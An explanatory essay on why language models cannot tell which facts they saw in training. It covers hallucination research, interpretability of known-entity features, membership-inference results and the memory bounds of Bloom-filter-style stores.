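# Separating episodic memory from generalization so that AI systems know what they know

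## What does it mean for a system to know that it has seen a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which determines the network's weights, a set of numbers, but the model does not keep the writing itself. It can often state facts from the writing, but it has no list of what the writing contained, so it cannot look up whether a particular fact was there. One proposed remedy is to build the system in two parts, a memory that keeps particular items as separate records and a network that learns patterns across many examples. Whether that would work depends largely on what we mean by asking whether the system has seen a fact.

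*Knowledge and memory* (Sloan, 2025) describes an everyday version of the problem. The writer and programmer Robin Sloan asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how to do something with a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Ruby. Claude suggested three methods (named operations that a programmer can call), one after another, and none of them existed. Sloan admits that anyone forced to guess, Sloan included, would have typed exactly the same names, because they were the names such methods ought to have had. But Sloan did not guess, because Sloan's memory held "no record of ever learning them". Sloan cannot attach a time and place to every Ruby method either, and speaks only of "some tag, some tether" that real knowledge has and a guess lacks.

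This is one person's introspection, but Sloan concludes from it that hallucination will remain a huge problem until some new kind of model lives in the world and has experiences. The useful observation here is that Sloan's best guess was identical to Claude's answer, but Sloan also checked where the guess had come from.

### How facts and patterns end up in the same weights

Training begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the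 penalty, then repeats these steps on more text.

Under this procedure, a sentence like "So-and-so was born on October 2, 1996" teaches a model both that a date follows the words "was born on" and that this particular date follows this particular name. Countless other sentences share the first pattern, but the second may appear in only one sentence in the whole corpus. The procedure teaches both through small changes to the same weights. No step stores the sentence or marks one part of the change as "fact" and the rest as "pattern". Researchers call the facts a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge.

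Language models learn general rules more reliably than isolated facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that a model that generates text is implicitly classifying texts as valid or invalid, and they prove that its rate of errors in generation is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify texts. Grammar and spelling patterns recur constantly, so a model learns to classify them well. Birth dates follow no rule, so if a person's date is missing from the training text, the model can't infer it from other facts about the person. But a date usually follows "was born on" in the training text, so a model that matches the statistics of the language will still write one.

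Their lower bound on the hallucination rate for such arbitrary facts is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen only once to estimate how many have not been seen at all. The bound holds even when the training text contains no errors, but it applies to the model right after next-token training, and later training can lower the rate.

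OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. In the paper of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

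The model should have abstained, meaning declined to answer or said that it did not know. Most tests of language models give it little reason to do so. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than abstaining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models still fail to abstain reliably. Its examples include questions that ask about the unknown future, rest on false premises or leave out necessary context. Few of these have much to do with whether a fact was in the training data. Whether a model should abstain depends on whether it can answer, and a record of which facts it has seen would settle only part of that.

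*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in a way that is closer than OpenAI's definition to the question of whether a system has seen a fact. It limits the term to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with text the user has supplied, and treats falsehood as a separate problem of factuality. Its example is a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which, at the end of 2024, names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it is consistent with the training data, so it is a hallucination only under OpenAI's definition.

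### Four questions about one birth date

That disagreement comes from running together properties that need separate names. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies for 100,000 invented people, one of whom, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996. Suppose that Forger were real. One can then ask four things about the date:

- Seen: did the training text contain it?
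- Producible: does the model give it when someone asks?
- True: is it Forger's actual date of birth?
- Inferable: could the model work it out from other things in the text, even if the text never stated it?

A model may have seen a fact in training and still be unable to produce it, and this is more common than one might expect. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies, then taught them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography in one fixed wording, a model could recite the biography and still fail to answer questions about it, with accuracy as low as zero. Rewording the biographies and shuffling their sentences during the original training largely fixed this. They found that this works because varied wording leads the model to attach the date to the person's name, whereas a single wording leaves it spread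 across the other words of the passage, where a question does not retrieve it.

Large commercial models show a milder form of the same gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could supply 95–98% of them when given the passage that led up to the fact. The same models failed on 25–33% when they had to answer questions in varied wordings and directions without working through intermediate steps. A system can also produce a fact it has never seen, by luck. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each birth date from 67,200 possibilities, so a blind guess could be right, though rarely.

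A model may have seen a claim that is false, because the source was wrong or out of date. If a newspaper misprinted Forger's birthday as October 12 and the model learned the misprint well, the model has seen the wrong date and can produce it. If no document ever mentioned Forger's real birthday, the model has not seen the true date. A model can also fail to produce a true date, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Suslov (2026) bases an experiment on the difference between seen and true in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, noting that a fact left out of training can still be true and that including a fact does not guarantee a correct answer.

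A system may also infer a fact it has never seen. Suppose no document states Forger's date of birth, but one describes Forger's thirtieth birthday party on October 2, 2026. The date can then be inferred. Language models do make such inferences, sometimes from much weaker evidence. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models described the behaviour they were being trained to show. A model that correctly answers "Paris" in such a case has never seen that fact stated, so the truthful answer to whether it has seen the fact before is no.

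Inferred facts can also be false. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) traces good and bad inferences to a single mechanism. A model that has learned where people live and what language they speak will correctly infer from where Raul lives that he speaks French. A model trained instead on where people live and which programming language they use, which have no causal connection, will infer just as readily that Raul codes in Java. Models also sometimes fail to produce facts that follow directly from what they have learned. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which band played its first gig there. Conversely, a model can produce a well-learned birth date even though nothing else in the text implies it.

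Only the first of these four properties concerns the system's own past, and an ordinary test score is weak evidence about it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that researchers have generally not established that the questions in standard factual benchmarks can be answered from a model's training data. A wrong answer might mean that the fact was missing from that data or that the model failed to retrieve it. This is why many experiments use invented people. The experimenter knows exactly who was in the training set, and in datasets such as the one behind *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), no fact can be derived from any other, which rules out inference.

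Suslov observes that leaving an invented person's biography out of training does not guarantee that its names and values are absent from the rest of the data. Forger's first name may belong to someone else, and many people have birthdays on October 2. Whether the model has seen a biography therefore depends on whether it has seen that combination of names and values.

### Episodes and general knowledge

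In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a distinction between episodic and semantic memory, which helps separate remembering the occasion of learning something from knowing it. Episodic memory, as he summarized it fifteen years later, is memory for personal events and the relations of time and place among them. Semantic memory is a person's organized knowledge of words, concepts, and the rules for handling them. Most people have semantic knowledge of their own date of birth but no episodic memory of being told it.

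In Tulving's 1972 account, semantic memory can infer and generalize but keeps no record of how it acquired its contents, as Renoult and Rugg point out in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. This describes a language model's weights fairly well. Tulving only later came to see episodic and semantic memory as separate systems, and he insisted throughout that they interact. A two-part AI system therefore draws more on his later view than on the 1972 chapter.

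The analogy is weaker on the episodic side. A training example is a string of tokens that didn't happen to anyone, and it has no time or place unless the developers record them. Allen-Zhu and Li, for instance, drew their biographies at random and joined them into blocks of 512 tokens before training. A developer could store each item with its source, its date and when the model processed it in training, which would provide something like the time and place of an episode. There would still be no one who experienced it, which Tulving's later work treated as central. This may not matter much for judging whether a system has seen a fact before, since that depends on exposure and not on what the exposure was like.

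Human episodic memory is also a poor model for a store that keeps exact records. Frise, in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, reports the prevailing view among researchers that remembering normally generates new content rather than simply retrieving stored content unchanged. A store that returned exact records would therefore do something human memory does not, and "episodic" in "episodic store" means only that the system can look up separate records one by one.

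### The proposal, and what reliable would mean

The proposed system has an episodic store and a generalizing network, a division of labour that one influential theory also attributes to the brain. The network handles language, patterns and inference. To tell whether it has seen a fact before, the system turns the fact into a query, searches the store for a matching record, and bases its answer on whether it finds one. The network's estimate of how plausible the fact sounds should not determine the answer.

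Something like this is easy to build if it doesn't have to do anything else. Kalai and colleagues describe a program consisting of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to anything outside them. It never hallucinates, but it also cannot write a letter or draw a conclusion that nobody entered. It is harder to give a network a record of what it has seen while preserving its ability to generalize and keeping memory use manageable. The network should not abstain whenever it finds no record, because it would then discard every sound inference along with the bad ones. It also should not treat everything in the record as true, since even a perfect record would include the misprinted birthday.

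The record also has to be complete. If the developers trained the network on more text than the store holds, a failed search shows only that the item is not in the store, and the network may still have seen it.

Memory researchers measure this kind of judgement with two rates. The hit rate is the share of seen items that the system calls "seen", and the false-alarm rate is the share of unseen items that it calls "seen". Neither rate means much alone, since a system that always answers "seen" has a hit rate of 100%. The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how often people ask about facts the system has not seen. If a system with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% is asked about 1,000 facts, of which it has seen 100, it will produce 90 hits and 90 false alarms, so its "seen" answers will be right half the time.

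The choice of unseen facts matters as much as their number. Near misses, unseen items that closely resemble seen ones, are harder to reject than a birth date for a person with an outlandish name. Memory researchers call them lures. Claude's three Ruby methods were lures, as they looked just like real ones. "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 12, 1996" is another, since it differs by a single digit from the sentence in the training data. Yet "Forger's date of birth is 2/10/96" ought to count as seen, although it shares far fewer characters with the original. A system that matches wording will tend to wrongly accept the first sentence about Forger and wrongly reject the second. One that matches general subject matter will correctly accept the second, but very likely accept the first as well.

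## How well can an ordinary language model tell what it has learned?

A language model without a separate memory store still carries some signal of what it has learned. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in three openly available models, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

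An ordinary language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises from layer to layer. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break such a list into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once. In the middle layers, they found some components that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The same components distinguished known from unknown players, films, cities and songs. In the smallest model, the best "unknown" component was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". This shows that it can detect some near misses, but these are chosen examples and don't establish a false-alarm rate.

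The components also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in the chat version of the smallest Gemma, it declined almost every question about unknown entities. When they removed that component's influence from the weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" component made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

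This is self-knowledge about what a model can produce, because the researchers sorted the entities by whether the model could answer questions about them. Their closest test of whether a model had seen something in training used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" components were active more often on these titles and the "known" components less often, although some of the titles may have appeared in the training data by coincidence.

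### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has a related mechanism. Components that favour declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and components that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it apologized and gave no answer for Michael Batkin, because his name didn't suppress the default.

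This mechanism responds to the name, but the question is about a particular fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known" components, and the model declined to answer once researchers suppressed them enough. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. The interventions in these experiments had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so this mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

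Whole tasks can also be misleadingly familiar. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale (2026) altered science and technology problems while keeping them coherent, and found an inconsistency of over 45% in models' judgements of whether they could solve them. Kale attributes this to models extending their confidence in memorized solutions to problems that only look similar.

### Wrong answers that come from recall

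The Karpathy answer was wrong but not random, since Karpathy does work on image recognition and related subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, set out to separate such errors from blind guesses. They turned 12,293 facts from the database Wikidata into unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. They then sorted the completions into three groups, with these counts for Llama:

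- Factual associations (3,506): correct answers.
- Associated hallucinations (1,406): wrong answers that depend heavily on the subject of the sentence. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is their example, since the two names often occur together in training text.
- Unassociated hallucinations (7,381): wrong answers that depend little on the subject, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of one Brenda Johnston, about whom the model knows nothing.

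To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They counted an error as associated if the blocking moved its predictions more than it moved those of the average correct answer. Many correct answers would presumably fail this demanding threshold, so the unassociated group may well contain some errors that rest on weaker associations.

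The groups differ because of how a model completes such a sentence. Early layers assemble information about the subject, middle layers move it to the last token, and later layers select an answer. The model has plenty of information about Obama to move, whether the sentence is about where he studied ("Chicago" is right) or where he was born ("Chicago" is wrong). It has very little about Johnston, so the state at the last token mostly reflects the wording of the sentence, which many other sentences share.

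Cheang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction. By layer 25 of Llama, the average similarity among last-token states was about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. Unassociated errors therefore form a cluster that a detector can learn to identify, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. Some of this pattern was inevitable because the labelling already depended on attention to the subject. But the same pattern appeared when they disrupted the internal states at the subject's name or at the last token, and neither disruption was used in the labelling.

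They then trained simple classifiers on the internal states. They also tried the probability of the answer and the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, neither of which requires access to those states. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

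| Signal | Unassociated errors: Llama | Unassociated errors: Mistral | Associated errors: Llama | Associated errors: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
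| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Associated errors are also more common on the subjects people ask about most. They rose from 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular group of subjects to 14% about the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states reflect whether a model is recalling something, and not whether the result is true.

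Llama's training data almost certainly mentions Obama and Chicago together many times, so its signal correctly indicates that the two belong together. But the signal includes no record of which statements connected them. It works like what memory researchers call familiarity, a graded sense of a match without any details.

This limits what developers can achieve by training a model to decline. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals, along with 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it refused associated errors no more often than correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that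 produced them. Both models are small by current standards, so larger systems may do better. The team also tested only short factual completions and no reasoning models.

### Facts that are stored but do not come out

Calderon and colleagues found that commercial models often fail to produce facts they have stored. They counted a fact as stored if a model usually got it right in at least one of two prompts that included the original passage. They counted it as known only if the model also got it right in all four questions that tested it, two asking for each end of the relation. Some of the gap between stored and known facts therefore comes from the stricter definition of "known".

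The gap is much wider for obscure facts, which the definitions cannot explain. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. When reasoning models worked through intermediate steps before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they showed no sign of having stored. Even with these steps, the leading models could not recall 11–12% of all the facts. An answer of "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the model's training data.

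Recognition was easier than recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order, but reversed questions were no harder for it in a multiple-choice test. This is encouraging, because the seen-before question requires only recognition. But a multiple-choice test always includes the right answer, so a model can succeed by choosing the best match, even if that match is weak. To judge a single statement, it has to decide whether the match is good enough.

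A language model also has no single place in its weights where a system could look up what it has learned. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced how two models with about 8 billion weights complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The models needed several layers to retrieve most facts, often not adjacent ones, and for most facts at least one other set of layers could also retrieve the fact.

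### Can a model list exactly what it was taught?

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether models could recall everything they had learned about a person and then stop. They invented thousands of diarists, each with one to eight entries, and made every entry a separate training document. They trained three families of older open models, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, on all the entries and on most of the requests to recall a diarist's entries in order. They then tested the models on the remaining requests, and accepted an answer only if it contained the right number of entries and no mistakes.

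Small models tended to produce a random number of diary entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models learned to stop at the right point if they trained on enough diarists. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million weights got 91.94% of the answers exactly right, against 21.56% for the smallest Pythia and 13.12% for the smallest Flan-T5. Merging each diarist's entries into one document improved every model and made Flan-T5 nearly perfect. The hard part was evidently gathering what the models had learned from separate documents, although recalling eight entries was no harder than recalling one.

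So weights can hold something like a count of what a model has learned about a person, though the conditions here were favourable. The models were trained repeatedly on the entries and on the exact task, and each entry had a number at the top. Prato and colleagues did not check how much of the models' general language ability survived this training. Given a diarist's first and third entries, the models went on to the fourth without going back for the second, which looks more like continuing a learned sequence than checking a list. All the questions concerned diarists from the training data, so the experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate for people outside that data.

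### Testing for exposure from outside

In membership inference, someone outside the model tries to work out from its outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Training raises the probability a model gives to the tokens it trained on, so the simplest test averages the logarithms of those probabilities over the text and classifies the text as seen if the average exceeds a threshold. But a predictable text scores well even if the model did not train on it. Some tests correct for this by comparing the score with how far a compression program can shrink the text, or by scoring only the least predictable tokens. A stronger correction measures how much more probable the text is under the model being tested than under a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text.

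On large training sets, tests that use no reference model do little better than chance. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts that the Pythia models had already been trained on, late in training, with texts they had not yet been trained on. No test scored significantly above 0.5, the chance level, on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, after matching seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best test averaged 0.68. The 15 tests that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.55 on text from the main stage of training, and increasing model size from 1 billion to 32 billion weights raised their overall average only from 0.56 to 0.61. In many earlier benchmarks, the seen texts were older than the unseen ones, so a test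 could score well just by detecting when a text was written.

A score near chance could mean that exposure leaves no trace or that the tests fail to detect it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by repeating an official 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The released model, which had been trained on the same data without the insertions, was an almost ideal reference.

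One exposure to a document left a trace in the model. Among 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner 85.4% of the time, by an average of about 2% per token. But this was rarely enough to identify a single document. Even with the ideal reference, the AUROC was 0.767, and a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged at that threshold would be false alarms. Without a reference, the AUROC ranged from about 0.52 to 0.57.

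Generalization is a large part of the problem. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the model also became better at predicting papers it had never seen. The probability of those unseen papers rose by an average of 0.0421 on the logarithmic scale, while training on a particular paper added just 0.0232. The probability of a text therefore reflects both what the model learned from that text and what it learned from similar ones, and the probability alone doesn't show how much came from each. The effect of training on a document also faded, and documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 training updates kept at most 21% of their measured peak effect by the end.

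Repetition makes the trace easier to find. For papers inserted once, twice, four times and eight times, the hit rate at 1% false alarms was 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% respectively. Eight exposures increased the average effect about sevenfold but only roughly doubled its variation between documents, so seen papers stood out much more clearly. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. All the rates also depend on the ideal reference.

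Some texts are easy to detect even though they were seldom repeated. Shi and colleagues found that their more effective tests averaged 0.90 on one set of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which occurred 1.25 times each on average, but 0.62 on web pages that occurred nine times. The form of a text also seems to matter. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, they detected 52% of the question-and-answer forum posts they had inserted once, but only 5.5% of the full scientific papers.

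More effort can improve the results. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that tests with 128 reference models can succeed on pretrained language models, but those models must be trained first. Pooling documents also helps. With their ideal reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. This could help in a copyright dispute, but not when a user asks about one birth date, because there is no collection to pool.

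### Asking the model directly

In two of their tests, Shi and colleagues questioned the model itself. One test gave it the beginning of a text and asked it to supply the rest, and the other asked it to pick the original wording from among altered versions. Both averaged 0.49 across the four sizes of OLMo 2, which is no better than guessing.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 a more direct yes-or-no question: whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "yes" even for entities about which it had got every fact wrong. Strengthening its internal "unknown" component while it processed a known name made "yes" less likely, so the component has some influence on the answer. Without this strengthening, the component was too weak to overcome the model's tendency to say yes.

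## How much memory does a reliable answer need?

Better training might fix some of these failures, but a system with too little memory to keep a record will make mistakes about what it has seen, however well it learns. In membership testing, a program receives a set of items, stores something about them in limited memory, and must later decide whether a given item was in the set. The seen-before question is a membership test in which the items are the facts in the training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how much memory a language model needs for such a test.

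### A filter that keeps no items

A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom proposed in 1970, can test membership without storing the items at all. It consists of a long row of bits, all set to 0 at first, and a few hash functions. Each hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a text into a position in the row, and even a small change to the text leads to an unrelated position. With three hash functions, the filter would handle Forger's birthday like this:

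1. To record "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", it runs the sentence through the three functions, which might give positions 17, 203 and 858.
2. It sets the bits at those positions to 1 and discards the sentence.
3. To check a sentence later, it computes that sentence's three positions and reads the bits there. If any of them is 0, nobody added the sentence, because adding it would have set all three to 1. If all three are 1, the filter answers "seen".

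The hit rate is therefore 100%. A false alarm occurs when stored sentences happen to have set all three bits for an unseen sentence. The three positions for the near miss with "October 12" are unrelated to those of the original, so it is no more likely to cause a false alarm than any other unseen sentence.

With the best choice of hash functions, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per item for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 4.8 more bits per item for each further tenfold reduction. The size of the items doesn't matter, so a whole book takes up the same room in the filter as a birth date.

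A design with no misses must use at least log₂(1/e) bits per item, where e is the false-alarm rate. Guo and Li credit this bound to a 1978 paper by Larry Carter and colleagues. A Bloom filter uses 44% more than this minimum.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which sentences are in the set, and both have a numbered list of every possible sentence. The sender has to send enough bits to pick out each sentence's place in the list. Now suppose the receiver also has a filter with a false-alarm rate of one in four. The receiver can cross out everything the filter rejects. If the set is a tiny part of the list, this leaves about a quarter of the list, and picking out a place in it takes two fewer bits per sentence. Those two bits must have come from the filter, so it holds at least two bits per sentence.

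### The cost of telling facts from non-facts

Guo and Li extend this bound to systems that miss some items, or that give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. They consider a large universe of plausible statements, a few of which are chosen at random to be the facts. The system stores what it can about the facts, then gives any statement a score between 0 and 1. Scores for facts and non-facts form two separate distributions. Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory per fact is the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the facts' distribution to the non-facts' distribution, among all pairs that meet the required error rates. The result is exact in the limit where the number of facts grows large but their share of the universe shrinks to zero.

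KL divergence measures how different one distribution is from another. Here, each score has a ratio, which is its frequency among facts divided by its frequency among non-facts, and the divergence is the average of the ratio's base-2 logarithm over the facts. If facts and non-facts get the same mix of scores, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero, so a system that can't tell them apart needs no memory. If the system answers "seen" for every fact and for one non-fact in four, the ratio for "seen" is 4 and the divergence is 2 bits, the same as in the classical bound.

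A system that is allowed to miss some facts needs less memory. For yes-or-no answers with a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate e, the minimum is

h · log₂(h/e) + (1 − h) · log₂((1 − h)/(1 − e)) bits per fact.

A hit rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 10% takes about 2.5 bits per fact, while recognizing every fact at the same false-alarm rate takes 3.3. With 2 bits per fact, a designer could choose a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, or about 45% and 1%. But accepting some misses doesn't let a system eliminate false alarms the way a Bloom filter eliminates misses. The memory needed to reject every non-fact grows without limit as the universe grows, unless the system rejects all the facts too.

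### Why some non-facts get the same confidence as facts

Suppose now that the system must estimate the probability that a statement is a fact, and that it is trained with log-loss, the penalty used in next-token training. One might hope that a system short of memory would give uncertain estimates, such as 90% for facts and 30% for unfamiliar statements. A developer could then set a threshold between the two.

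Guo and Li prove that this is not the best use of the memory. The unique optimal solution gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most non-facts zero confidence, but a share q of them get the same confidence as a fact. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so q depends only on how much memory the system devotes to each fact.

The reasoning is roughly that the memory can only rule statements out. Any statement the system can rule out should score zero, because a higher score adds to the penalty. The rest look just like facts, so they should get the same score as facts. To give doubtful non-facts a middling score, the system would have to tell them apart from facts, and if it could do that, it should score them zero.

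With 2 bits per fact, q is a quarter. If training includes equal numbers of facts and non-facts, the best shared confidence is 80%. Out of 100 facts and 100 non-facts, 125 statements get this score and 100 of them are facts, so the confidence is right on average. But the system also assigns 80% confidence to a quarter of all possible non-facts, and non-facts may be far more common outside training.

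No threshold can separate these false alarms from the facts. A threshold of 75% accepts all of both, and one of 85% rejects everything. The developer could make the system reject some of the accepted statements at random, but lowering the hit rate to 45% this way would still leave a false-alarm rate of about 11%. A filter designed for that hit rate could have had a false-alarm rate of 1% with the same memory.

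### Tests on small and pretrained networks

Guo and Li first trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as facts. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 weights. Each of the 30,000 training passes used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. As predicted, some non-facts got the same high scores as facts. This pattern was clearest when the facts' scores were close together. When training put little emphasis on the facts, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out, which the theory doesn't predict.

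They then computed the KL divergence between the networks' scores for facts and for non-facts, and compared it with the smallest divergence that could produce equally low penalties. The networks' divergence was about 12% above this minimum, and they held close to 2 bits per weight. An exact record of the same strings, with no false alarms, would take about 58 bits per string.

Giving the facts more weight in training made the networks recognize them more confidently but sharply increased false alarms. It also reduced how much information the networks stored per fact. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasize rejecting non-facts.

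In a second experiment, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion weights, on 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers. Some runs used random IDs and others used real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had a genuine prefix and a correct check digit, so the model could not reject them for looking wrong. They froze the original weights and trained at most 208,896 added ones.

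The 12 runs were 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but brought the model no closer to the minimum, even for ISBNs, whose format it may already have learned. The added weights held only 0.17–0.27 bits each. One ISBN run stored about 3.4 bits per number, which would mean a false-alarm rate of at least 9% if the model had no misses.

Both experiments explicitly trained a network to separate listed items from everything else, which ordinary language-model training does not do. They are good evidence that networks use limited memory in roughly the way the theorem predicts, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's hallucinations come from a lack of memory.

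### A billion facts

Each extra bit per fact halves the false-alarm rate, so a reliable answer takes less memory than one might expect. The table gives the theoretical minimum memory for a store that never misses a fact it holds, and the number of weights needed to hold that much information at 2 bits per weight.

| False-alarm rate | Bits per fact | Memory for a billion facts | Equivalent number of weights |
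|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0.25 GB | 1 billion |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.8 GB | 3.3 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.25 GB | 5 billion |
| One in a million | 20 | 2.5 GB | 10 billion |

A system could easily need a false-alarm rate as low as one in a million. Suppose a network doesn't know Forger's birthday and checks all 67,200 possible dates against the filter. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter would accept about 67 wrong dates along with the right one, but at one in a million it would probably accept no wrong ones.

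Allen-Zhu and Li measured the figure of 2 bits per weight on synthetic facts, and estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small transformers trained on random labels. At these rates, the filter for a billion facts would need the equivalent of 5.5 billion to 25 billion weights, in addition to those the network needs for everything else it learns.

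Producing a fact takes a different amount of memory from recognizing it. Picking one date out of 67,200 takes about 16 bits, and some data structures store little more than that per person, without keeping the names. They return the right date for everyone in the set and an arbitrary date for anyone else. They can check a complete claim quite well. A claim pairing Forger with October 12 would fail because the structure would return October 2 for Forger, and a claim about someone outside the set would pass by chance only once in 67,200 times.

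This structure doesn't record whether it has a date for a given person. That would also require a filter on the names, which takes 10 more bits per person for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A developer who cares only about the number of right answers has no reason to store those extra bits.

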